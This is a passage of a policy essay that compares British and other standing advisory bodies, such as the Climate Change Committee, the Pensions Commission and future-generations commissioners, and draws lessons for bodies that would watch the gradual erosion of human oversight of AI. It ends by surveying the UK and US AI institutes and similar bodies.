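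Severe floods in the winters of 2013–14 and 2015–16 showed how a standing body can use a focusing event. The adaptation sub-committee had already analysed years of underinvestment in flood defences, so when the floods put pressure on politicians, it had an explanation that went beyond the immediate damage. Members of Parliament cited that work in the debates that followed, always to argue for doing more, and the government eventually raised spending.

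A scheduled report also gives politicians an occasion to discuss a problem when no disaster has prompted them to. The committee published its 2025 progress report on 25 June. Hansard's *Climate Change Committee Report* (2025) records that on 15 July an MP asked in the Commons what it implied for government policy. The minister credited the government with progress and attacked the Conservatives. The exchange put the subject on the agenda but produced no commitment.

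These results call for some caution because Fankhauser sat on the committee from 2008 to 2016, as CCCEP's *How influential is the UK's Committee on Climate Change?* (2018) discloses, and the committee's chairman, Lord Deben, made 5.8 per cent of all the mentions from his seat in the Lords. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, have since extended the work to 2019–2025, using more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions. The committee therefore seems to have remained prominent through Brexit, COVID-19 and the rise in living costs, though the two studies may have used different counting methods.

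### What the government does with 700 recommendations

Politicians can cite advice for years without anyone acting on it, so a second group of researchers, Dudley and colleagues, examined the recommendations themselves. They found 700 in the executive summaries of 19 progress reports from 2009 to 2020, 511 on cutting emissions and 189 on adaptation. They coded each one by its addressee, its sector, any targets and how far it challenged existing policy. Most recommendations were for the government to pursue its existing aims more effectively. Only 3 per cent of those on emissions addressed the question of which social values policy should serve.

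They also checked whether the committee had made each recommendation before. The committee had no power to act, but it often raised the same subjects again. It had repeated 43 per cent of its recommendations on emissions and 42 per cent of those on adaptation. Eleven of the repeated adaptation recommendations were about buildings, mostly homes that overheat.

A later study, *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), compared recommendations with the government's written replies. It sorted 592 replies into acceptances, rejections and non-committal answers. The government accepted 23 per cent, and it accepted only 2 per cent in full.

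Some summaries misstate the second figure, the share of recommendations accepted in full. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from the British climate research centre CAST, gives it as 2 per cent of the accepted recommendations. Dudley's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023), contains the underlying counts. Of 592 recommendations, the government accepted 134, rejected 279 and gave non-committal answers to 179. It accepted 12 in full, which is 2 per cent of all 592 and about 9 per cent of the 134 it accepted.

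Most replies were partial acceptances or partial rejections. In a partial acceptance, the government might endorse the general idea but none of the details, or agree to something it had already decided for another reason. In 2013, for example, the committee asked for more support for poor households with electric heating. The government agreed with the aim but pointed to a change it was making after a separate review of fuel poverty. In a partial rejection, the government often said that its policy already did what the committee wanted. The 23 per cent therefore measures what officials were willing to write, and it could overstate or understate the committee's effect on policy.

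Acceptance also fell over time, from 43 per cent of recommendations on emissions in 2009 to 2011 to 18 per cent in 2012 to 2020. In 2019 the government accepted one out of 48. Dudley interviewed 36 people, mostly from the committee and the government, and one founding member of the committee recalled a "honeymoon period" that ended after the 2011 carbon budget. By then the political consensus had weakened, and the committee had moved from power stations, which most voters never think about, to home heating, which they pay for directly. This is close to the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people discover what a solution will cost. The duty to respond kept officials writing replies throughout, even as ministers became less willing to agree.

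The content of a recommendation also affected whether the government accepted it. Emissions recommendations that covered several sectors had odds of acceptance more than four times those of recommendations aimed at one sector, and a numerical target or deadline cut the odds by 59 per cent. Interviewees said that broad advice commits the government to less, and that officials avoided targets because others could easily check whether the government had met them. A committee that cared only about its acceptance rate would therefore write vague recommendations.

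CAST advises climate bodies to keep their recommendations short, clear and direct, which is better for accountability even if fewer are accepted. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* adds that accepted recommendations were more likely to contain a single action. Dudley's interviewees supported this, but the number of actions had no significant effect on acceptance in the thesis's statistical models.

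### Why repeating advice may work

For adaptation, repetition was the only characteristic that predicted acceptance. Dudley and colleagues report that the government was nearly five times likelier to accept repeated advice than new advice. The thesis gives an odds ratio of 4.46. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so the difference in probability is smaller than "five times" suggests. If a new recommendation had a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, a repeated one would have a chance of about 44 per cent.

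The interviews offer three explanations. Evidence and outside support can build up between reports. A more sympathetic minister may replace the one who refused. And officials often can't work out what a new proposal would cost and get other departments to agree within three months, so they reject it or promise to consider it, but have done that work by the time it comes back. Some officials recalled advising ministers to accept repeated advice because the problem "was not going away".

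All three explanations depend on the body still existing. A temporary commission makes its proposals to one set of ministers, and if they say no, it can't try again with their successors.

However, the statistical evidence is thin, covering 108 adaptation recommendations, of which the government accepted 29. The model could not produce usable estimates for individual sectors, probably because some had too few acceptances. The committee also chose which recommendations to repeat, and it may have returned to those already gaining support.

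For emissions, where the sample was more than four times as large, repetition had no significant effect. This may be because the committee kept making recommendations it knew ministers would refuse. A staff member gave diet and demand for flights as examples. From 2009 to 2019 the government also consistently rejected proposals to replace fossil-fuel boilers with cleaner heating. But several interviewees believed that years of repetition had changed how officials thought about heat pumps well before the government accepted anything in writing. If they are right, a study of written replies misses some of the committee's influence, but their belief is hard to test.

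### Would the same things have happened without the committee?

None of these studies measured what the government did after it accepted a recommendation. In 2019 the committee asked ministers to build adaptation into the new scheme that pays farmers for looking after the land. The government agreed in part, which would be counted as a success in a tally of acceptances. But Baroness Brown, who chaired the Adaptation Committee, told Dudley that the right words had since appeared in the scheme's plans, without the policy measures.

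The larger gap is the lack of a comparison. Britain's emissions fell by more than 40 per cent between 1990 and 2018 while its economy grew by about 70 per cent. The fall began well before the Act and sped up afterwards. Averchenkova and colleagues present the committee as an important contributor, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing countries would not easily settle this, because countries that create strong climate committees may already be more determined to cut emissions. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* notes that more than 40 countries have climate advisory bodies and that evidence of their effectiveness is limited.

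The committee's best-known success is the reform of the electricity market, which it called for in 2009 and kept pressing for until Parliament passed it in 2013. Averchenkova and colleagues describe the committee as instrumental. But an official who spoke to Dudley thought the government would have reformed the market anyway, since the energy regulator and the grid operator also wanted it. The record of what the committee said and when Parliament acted fits both accounts.

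The evidence for a duty to respond is a little firmer. The Adaptation Committee made recommendations from 2010, but the government did not have to answer any of its reports until 2015. The committee made 189 recommendations, and the 108 replies on adaptation that Dudley analysed all date from 2015 or later. This suggests that the duty got the committee answers it might not otherwise have received. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils* (2021) also identifies a legal obligation to respond as a strong influence on whether advice has an effect. Even a refusal is useful, because Parliament can see from it which risks the government has chosen not to act on.

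### How far the climate case carries over to AI

The UK's Climate Change Committee gets most of its authority from being able to state, in tonnes, how far the government is from meeting the carbon budget Parliament has set. A standing body for AI would have no such target unless legislators first agreed on what to measure. Without one, it would have to argue about whether a problem existed before it could report on progress.

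Adaptation is therefore a closer parallel to the erosion of oversight than emissions are. It has no single target, its effects are scattered across public services, and the department in charge has little authority over the others. Dudley found that recommendations on emissions had about twice the odds of rejection when they went to departments without formal responsibility for climate change. Committee staff struggled even to get meetings with the department that controlled building standards. An AI body that told a benefits agency to keep training human caseworkers could expect similar resistance, because the agency would have to pay for the training while another department was responsible for AI policy.

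The adaptation advice was still of some use without a single number. The government accepted 27 per cent of the adaptation recommendations that it answered, slightly more than the 22 per cent for emissions.

Speed is a more serious problem. If advice succeeds mainly on its second or third appearance, an annual report takes two or three years to change a policy. That delay is tolerable for flood defences, but for capability accumulation it could mean that officials accept a testing rule only after the models it was written for have gone out of use. An AI body could report more often, but officials have already complained that three months was too short to consider new proposals properly.

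### The Pensions Commission of 2002–2005

Britain's main expert body on pensions was temporary. The government appointed the Pensions Commission in 2002, and the commission dissolved after publishing its main recommendations in 2005. Its chairman was Adair Turner, a former head of the employers' organisation the CBI, and its other members were the trade unionist Jeannie Drake and the academic John Hills. Their problem was even slower than climate change. People were living longer, and employers were closing schemes that promised a pension based on salary. Unlike American Social Security in 1982, the state pension had no date on which it would run out of money.

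The Turner commission made the argument manageable by setting out the alternatives. If people live longer, a country must choose some mixture of poorer pensioners, higher taxes, more saving and later retirement. The commission ruled out poorer pensioners, leaving others to argue about the balance between the remaining three. It proposed a flat-rate state pension, supplemented first by workplace saving and then by voluntary saving. The workplace saving would rely on automatic enrolment, in which employers sign workers up to a pension and workers can opt out.

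*Pensions 2050* (2026), the interim report of the Turner commission's successor, the Second Pensions Commission, describes the results. About 11 million more people have begun saving since automatic enrolment started in 2012. Nine in ten eligible employees now save into a workplace pension, and 8 to 10 per cent opt out. The full state pension has reached about 30 per cent of median full-time pay, as the Turner commission envisaged. The report also notes that pensioner poverty halved between 1997–98 and 2010–11, but automatic enrolment had not yet begun, so it cannot explain that fall.

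Labour ministers legislated for automatic enrolment, and a Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition introduced it. Several features of the plan probably helped the consensus survive the change of government. The state, employers and workers all paid something, so no group could say it bore the whole cost. A commission with members from business and the unions had already tested the bargain on the people most likely to oppose it. The government gave employers long notice and phased in the costs. Once the scheme was running, it needed little political attention. Workers who did nothing kept saving each month, and a minister who wanted to stop the scheme would have had to take away a popular benefit.

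The Turner commission had a far higher acceptance rate than the Climate Change Committee, but comparing the two rates is unfair. Turner's group offered one package to a government that had asked for it, while the committee sends ministers dozens of demands a year, many of them unwelcome. The committee's advice on carbon budgets is more comparable to Turner's package, and Parliament adopted most of that advice too.

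### Why Britain needed a second commission

The Turner commission foresaw that its settlement would need adjusting and recommended a permanent successor to keep the system under review. The government preferred to commission occasional reviews. The law later required regular reviews of the state pension age, but no independent body had a continuing duty to examine the whole system.

In 2025 the government appointed a Second Pensions Commission of three people, including Drake, who had sat on the first. By then much of the problem had returned. The new commission estimates that 43 per cent of working-age people, about 15 million, are saving too little to reach the retirement incomes that the Turner commission treated as a reasonable aspiration. For a median full-time worker, that was about two-thirds of earnings before retirement.

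Some of the shortfall arose because many people never added the voluntary savings that Turner's group had expected. Other parts of the plan gradually moved away from their original purpose. The legal minimum contribution, 8 per cent of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, was meant to be a floor, but a third of eligible private-sector employees, and half of the lowest paid, receive exactly that. The upper earnings limit has fallen in real terms, so it caps minimum contributions for a growing number of higher earners. About 4 million employees are outside automatic enrolment because of their age or low pay.

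Conditions outside the pension system also changed. Wages grew slowly and fewer people came to own their homes, so more pensioners will pay rent. The commission projects that renters will make up half of all pensioners in poverty by 2050. Standing bodies exist to report trends like these, many of which the commission says began decades ago and are already clearly visible.

It is less certain whether such a body would have made much difference. Judging by the Climate Change Committee's record, it might have recommended higher contributions every year and been refused each time. Higher contributions cost workers and employers money immediately, and even the new commission has accepted that any change in rates must wait until after the current parliament. But yearly refusals would at least have put the drift on record, and the proposal would have been ready for any minister willing to accept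 it.

A twenty-year gap between commissions did limited damage to pensions because populations age predictably and most savers still have time to adjust. AI policy would go out of date much sooner. A temporary AI commission could still be useful after it dissolved if, like Turner's, it set up a routine that continues by default, such as the yearly re-check of a sample of benefit claims. But somebody else would have to keep updating what the sample covered as the AI system took over new kinds of claim.

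## Why are such bodies ignored, absorbed or abolished?

A standing body can advise a new minister only if it outlasts the old one, and many do not. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies that represent future generations in government or parliament. He found 25 such bodies in 17 countries, and 16 of the bodies still existed. The other nine had lasted nine years on average, or roughly two parliamentary terms.

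The four bodies compared here had different outcomes. The British Treasury absorbed the National Infrastructure Commission, Israel left its commissioner's post empty and then abolished it, Hungary demoted its ombudsman, and Wales still has its commissioner.

### Four bodies and their fates

The National Infrastructure Commission advised the British government on long-term needs in transport, energy, water and digital networks. The idea came from a 2013 review for the Labour Party by the engineer John Armitt, which proposed an independent commission created by law. The Conservative chancellor George Osborne set one up without legislation in October 2015 and chose a Labour peer, Andrew Adonis, to chair it. Ministers planned legislation in 2016, dropped it, and in 2017 made the commission an executive agency of the Treasury. The government promised to answer each of the commission's main assessments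 within a year, but did not answer the July 2018 assessment until November 2020. In April 2025 a Labour government merged the commission and the office that oversaw major projects into a new Treasury unit.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001 on the initiative of one member from a small liberal party. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), an atlas of such institutions from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes an unusually strong office. Almost every bill went to the commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham. If he thought a bill would clearly affect future generations, the committee handling it had to hear his assessment, and he decided how long he needed to prepare it. This let him delay bills, which mattered most for budget laws with a deadline. Shoham used this power cautiously because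 a simple majority could change the law that created his office, but he informally threatened to use it while pressing for a law to bring disabled children into ordinary schools. Of the 166 legislative initiatives his office launched, 93 succeeded.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a successor, although the law required one. The post was formally abolished in 2010. The reasons given included the office's cost, about €400,000 a year, and a dispute over how much power an appointed expert should have over elected members.

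In Hungary, campaigners from the group Védegylet needed three attempts to get an Ombudsman for Future Generations. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in 2007, after the sponsors agreed to limit the office to environmental matters. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, suspend administrative measures that threatened the environment pending a review of their legality, and seek a ruling from the Constitutional Court. In 18 months his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It also stopped a change to a Budapest district's development plan that would have increased building and pollution.

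In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority, enough to rewrite the constitution. It made the ombudsman a deputy of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and the deputy now needs the Commissioner's agreement to use the office's powers. Fülöp, who had also clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government, resigned in September 2012.

Wales created its office after the British government closed the Sustainable Development Commission by withdrawing funding. Welsh ministers first appointed a temporary commissioner, and the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 then made the post permanent. The Act requires most Welsh public bodies to set and pursue long-term goals. The commissioner monitors them, and a body that rejects one of the commissioner's recommendations must publish its reasons.

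The best-known Welsh case is a planned £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The commissioner argued that the road was incompatible with the Act, and the first minister said the Act had been instrumental in the decision to cancel it in 2019. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a study for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The office has had less effect elsewhere. Rose and Hoffmann quote the Auditor General for Wales, who found that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended" and that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought.

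| Body | Legal basis | Strongest power | Budget and staff | Early supporters | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Commission (UK) | None in statute | Published advice, with a promised reply | Set by the Treasury | A Labour-commissioned review; a Conservative chancellor | Merged into a Treasury unit, April 2025 |
| Commissioner for Future Generations (Israel) | Ordinary law | Delaying bills | About €400,000; up to 4 staff | One member of a small party, then broad support in the Knesset | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
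| Ombudsman for Future Generations (Hungary) | Constitution and ordinary law | Suspending administrative measures; going to court | Just under €1 million; 35 staff | A campaign group, then nearly all of parliament | Demoted to a deputy from 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner (Wales) | Ordinary law | Requiring published reasons for refusals | About £1.6 million; 27 staff | Welsh ministers, after a public consultation | Active |

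### Testing the explanations

An Act of Parliament seems the obvious way to protect such a body. British ministers could merge the National Infrastructure Commission by reorganising their own departments, whereas they would need votes in both houses to abolish the Climate Change Committee. Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, researchers and advocates, several of whom thought legislation had made the Welsh office more durable.

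But Israel's commissioner was also established by law, and politicians got around it by leaving the post empty. Hungary's ombudsman was written into the constitution, but that was no protection against a government able to change the constitution. In Rose's data, three of the six bodies inside a government or parliament have no specific legal basis, yet four of the six survive. A statute seems to help most against a quiet reorganisation, because opponents then have to argue for abolition in public, but it cannot make them fill a vacancy or read a report.

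Another explanation is that strong powers make a body enemies. Rose scored each body out of 21 for its formal capacity to influence decisions, counting its powers, legal basis, and access to the branches of government and stages of policymaking. The Hungarian ombudsman and the Israeli commissioner scored highest, and neither survived in its original form. The four lowest scorers no longer exist either. Rose suggests that politicians see a strong body as a rival and a very weak one as superfluous.

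This pattern is based on six bodies, and one of the weak ones was the temporary Welsh commissioner, whom ministers always meant to replace. The score also measures formal powers rather than how they were used. Shoham hardly used his, but that did not save the office. Still, the Israeli dispute was about the strength of the mandate, which fits Rose's account. A weak body may also survive but be unable to do its job. Malta's Guardian of Future Generations has five members and a budget of €70,000 a year. In 2015 all its members resigned because they could not do the job with the resources they had. The government later appointed new members, but Rose and Hoffmann describe the institution as largely symbolic.

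Averchenkova and colleagues recommend a middle option, requiring the government to consider a body's advice at critical stages and explain any refusal publicly. This makes the advice harder to ignore without giving an unelected official a veto. The Climate Change Committee and the Welsh commissioner both work roughly this way.

Dependence on one ministry explains the British case well. The Treasury housed and funded the National Infrastructure Commission and set the spending limits for its proposals, so other institutions had little say when the Treasury took over its work. Dependence can also narrow a body's audience. One interviewee told Averchenkova and colleagues that when a climate commission reports to the climate or environment minister, "nobody else sees it as their business". But independence from ministries did not protect the Israeli and Hungarian offices, which answered to parliament.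 The Welsh commissioner, by contrast, depends on the Welsh Government, which makes the appointment, controls the budget and can dismiss an unfit office-holder. The Welsh office may be safer than this suggests because its work involves dozens of public bodies. Some officials in those bodies had wanted changes for years, and the Act gave them a law to cite when their managers resisted.

Interviewees mentioned cross-party support more often than any other protection, but all four bodies had broad support, or at least supporters in rival parties, when they began. So did the Climate Change Act, which only a handful of MPs opposed in 2008. Politicians can easily support a new body because it has not yet asked them to do anything unpopular. A better test is whether anyone with influence would lose something if the body closed. Labour and the Conservatives had both backed an infrastructure commission,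 but neither party's voters had much reason to notice when it disappeared.

The Welsh office has faced only part of this test. Labour led every Welsh government from the office's creation until the election of May 2026, so for ten years no rival party could close it. Before that election, two of the interviewees warned that the office was not immune to politics and that the vote could be a turning point.

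In Rose's figures, eight of the ten bodies made up of representatives from business, unions, environmental groups and other sectors survive, compared with four of the nine independent guardians, such as commissioners and ombudsmen. The representative councils may last because their members report back to large organisations that can defend them, or because their powers are too modest to provoke opposition. The data are not enough to separate the two explanations. The published comparisons are also less independent than their number suggests, because Rose wrote both the atlas's case studies and the 2024 article, and Averchenkova and colleagues draw heavily on that article.

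### Insulating politicians from decisions, or binding them to rules

Some of the fragility may come from the basic design. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes between insulating and constraining devices. An insulating device moves authority from elected politicians to an independent body whose members do not stand for election. Some of these bodies make final decisions, as independent central banks do when they set interest rates. Others mainly advise and monitor, like the three offices for future generations. A constraining device leaves politicians in charge but binds them to a rule they cannot break without consequences. Examples are a constitutional duty to protect the environment and a tax whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose.

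The Climate Change Act constrains ministers with carbon budgets and has an insulated body, the Climate Change Committee, check whether ministers are meeting the budgets.

González-Ricoy finds several weaknesses in insulating officials from elections. Insulation doesn't make them care about the future, and research on judges and central bankers suggests that their motives are no less partisan than other people's. Voters also find it hard to tell what appointed experts want. In survey experiments by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, people were no more willing to support a long-term investment when an independent body would manage it. Binding rules did increase support, apparently by making people more confident that the promised benefits would arrive. An insulated body therefore starts with few committed supporters, and the people it exists to protect cannot vote against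 a government that closes it because they are children or not yet born.

Compliance with rules is easier to monitor. If a law reserves a tax for early education and a minister spends the money on something else, journalists can report the breach. A rule can also give living voters a stake, for instance by giving poor households the revenue from selling emission permits. But a fixed rule is hard to adapt to new information, and politicians can exploit any flexibility written into it. González-Ricoy concludes that constraining rules generally work better, but that insulated bodies are better at handling policies whose effects are distant and uncertain.

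AI makes this choice harder than climate does. A tonne of carbon dioxide will mean the same thing in 2050 as it does now, so Parliament can set a limit in tonnes and leave it in place. A limit based on an AI model's score on one test could become useless within months as models master the test or learn to recognise it. The need to keep updating the measure is a reason to rely more on an expert body and less on a fixed rule, but AI policy would then depend heavily on expert bodies, which governments find easiest to close.

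### The democratic objection

This comparison has so far treated the closure of a body as a failure, but opponents of such bodies may see it as democracy working. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if the party won a majority at the next general election. Repeal would abolish the Climate Change Committee, which the Act created.

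The Conservative Party gives its reasons in the *Candidates Covenant*, a set of commitments that every candidate must now sign. It argues that reaching net zero would either make people much poorer or cost the state more than it can afford. The party objects to the target itself, so it does not think delaying individual carbon budgets would be enough. The covenant promises to protect the environment in ways compatible with growth and affordable energy, including more North Sea oil and gas.

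This argument is mostly about cost, but it is also about democracy. Voters disagree about how much to pay now for a safer climate later, and they settle such disagreements through elections. Under the Act, a new government inherits a target and carbon budgets that earlier parliaments chose. Ministers who think the price is too high face public criticism from the committee and possibly a court case. Badenoch defended the covenant in similar terms: "when they vote Conservative, they get Conservative" (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR and scrapping*).

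Free-market economists also doubt that any committee could know in advance when people should replace their boilers or cars. They would rather put a price on carbon and let households and companies find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, has long criticised detailed government planning of the energy system. If these critics are right, expert plans narrow the choices of consumers as well as those of voters.

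Political philosophers make a more general version of this objection, which González-Ricoy sets out. Political equality requires that no group of living people have more power than others over decisions about the future. Democratic control requires decision-makers to answer to the people they decide for. An official who represents the unborn meets neither requirement, because living voters did not choose the official and the unborn cannot complain. The philosopher Anja Karnein warns that such officials could self-righteously invoke the alleged interests of future people to avoid their duties to people alive today.

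### Replies to the objection

Defenders can answer that the Climate Change Committee decides nothing, since Parliament set the 2050 target and votes on each carbon budget. VoteClimate's *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes*, a list kept by a campaign group, records a Commons vote on the latest budget on 24 June 2026. But the committee's published advice makes it politically harder for ministers to disagree, which helped the carbon budget survive the Treasury's opposition in 2011. Defenders cannot credit the committee with this influence and then call its advice harmless when critics object. They can still argue that influence through argument is legitimate in a democracy, and that elected members decide the legally binding parts of the system.

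González-Ricoy reports another reply, from Philip Pettit and Graham Smith, that an unelected body raises less serious concerns if an elected legislature can revoke its powers. The Conservative pledge shows that British voters can bring about repeal of the Act by electing a majority that promised it. This also makes the committee vulnerable, because a body that is fully answerable to each new majority cannot be safe from it.

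González-Ricoy argues that defenders of existing institutions, and not only reformers, should have to prove their case, because a parliament that runs up debts or damages the climate harms people who have no vote. He compares future people to an unconscious patient, whom a doctor may legitimately treat without consent by protecting the patient's interests. The comparison works best for basic needs such as clean water, because people in any century will have them. It gives much weaker support for letting an official decide how much economic growth today's voters should give up.

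Smith proposes involving the public in the body's work, for example through panels of ordinary citizens. Two interviewees who knew the Welsh office well thought the 2014 national consultation had made communities feel that the law was theirs. Averchenkova and colleagues also cite a six-country survey in which support for such institutions exceeded 75 per cent. However, politicians ended the Israeli and Hungarian offices, and general public approval would not necessarily have stopped them.

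The democratic objection is strongest against a body that can block elected politicians, as Shoham could for a time. It is much weaker against a duty to give reasons, because a government can meet that duty by telling voters it has considered the advice and thinks the cost too high.

### Where the repeal effort stands

As of early December 2026 the Climate Change Act was still in force. Ward's (2025) *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, a response from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, disputed Badenoch's case within days of the pledge. The party has since hardened its position. *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists a proposal for repeal by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie for 2 September 2026, and the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) is a private member's bill from the same session. Such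 bills seldom become law without government support, and the Labour government was still using the Act to set carbon budgets that summer.

Badenoch launched the covenant on 27 November. It binds sitting MPs as well as new candidates, and anyone who refuses to sign cannot stand for the party. Signatories must support repealing the Act, including its 2050 target and carbon budgets, and the party expects them to vote for the necessary legislation. Conservative governments kept the Act from 2010 to 2024 and tightened its target in 2019. The cross-party support that protected the committee for most of its existence has therefore ended, and the committee's future depends largely on the next general election.

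### What an AI body could expect

A body that watched for the erosion of oversight would have to criticise agencies for savings they were proud of. If it could also suspend any government AI system while it checked whether staff could still do the work without the system, every minister with a delayed project would have a reason to want the body closed, much as members of the Knesset had reason to resent an official who could delay their bills. Requiring agencies to publish their reasons for rejecting the body's advice would make fewer enemies, and would be easier to defend on democratic grounds because elected ministers would keep the final decision.

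The body would also need a statute. Without one, ministers could change its purpose by reorganising their departments, as the US government did in 2025 when it remade its AI Safety Institute.

Defenders would be harder to find, because people who receive slightly worse decisions from an automated agency may never learn of it and so are unlikely to campaign for its watchdog. The Welsh law suggests one way to create supporters inside government. Each agency could have a legal duty to keep enough trained staff to check its AI systems, and to report on them every year. A manager in the benefits agency who wanted to keep training caseworkers could then cite the duty if the finance department proposed cutting the course.

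Unions, professional associations and AI companies could give the body outside support if they had seats on a council attached to it. The companies would probably use their seats to argue for milder advice. Limiting them to a minority of seats and publishing the council's disagreements would reduce that risk, but the companies might then care less about whether the body survived.

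## Who watches AI's slow risks today?

None of the main bodies that watch AI today has its own statute or a right to a public reply from ministers. As of December 2026, Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models. Two international groups of scientists review the evidence, one for the United Nations (UN) and one for the *International AI Safety Report*. Since October, outside evaluators have been working inside the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares their legal basis, funding and freedom to speak, and shows whether they look at gradual risks or only at acute ones, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

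| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Freedom to publish | Duty on others to answer | Gradual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | UK government | No statutory right, but publishes often | None | Some, within a security remit |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision | $10 million a year of federal money | None in practice; it has stopped publishing its research | None | Little sign of any |
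| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | UN | Yes | None, though governments discuss its report | Yes, outside military uses |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Agreement between governments | Mainly UK government | Yes | None | Yes |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Private agreements | Varies by evaluator | Yes, subject to redactions | None in law | Depends on the agreed scope |

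The European Union (EU) comes closest to having a body set up by law to watch for slow AI risks. Its AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office to a general-purpose model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. That wording suits a model that could help somebody build a weapon, but a slow decline in officials' ability to check AI would be hard to present as a concrete risk from one model.

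### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to give ministers their own technical expertise. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presented this expertise as a first step that would inform regulation. Parliament has still not passed a general AI law, so the institute relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing.

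Voluntary access has sometimes worked well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement.

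Ministers can change the AI Security Institute's purpose, or move it to another department, without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain why he was renaming it from the AI Safety Institute. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He left room for it to study dangers that come from AI models themselves, without a malicious user. The institute's own website lists it as part of the science department, but the government's central site lists it under the Cabinet Office, which may mean that ministers are moving it.

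The AI Security Institute has examined part of the erosion of oversight. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts to map how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents, and how that oversight could get worse. The paper covers technical oversight by specialists. If caseworkers at a benefits agency no longer read the files, the problem is staffing and skills, which fits less clearly within a security remit.

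In late November the institute's two directors told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

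So a standing body warned a head of government about a gradual risk, and he acted within days. But the public learned of the warning because Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute had no statutory right to publish its advice against a prime minister's wishes.

The letter's influence is also hard to isolate because, the week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A body with a wider remit could have asked for that review to also check whether staff could still do their work without AI.

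Government spending shows a similar emphasis on acute risks. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Of these items, only the jobs research is devoted to a gradual change, though its yearly sum is not directly comparable with the totals for whole programmes.

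### The American centre

The US institute also began in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

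The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's.

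During the summer the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Even if they are right, far fewer people would see the centre's findings. The Climate Change Committee's influence came largely from opposition politicians quoting its published reports, which members of Congress cannot do with reports they have not seen. The White House has also not published its own voluntary framework for testing models since completing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing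 AI models remains hidden*.

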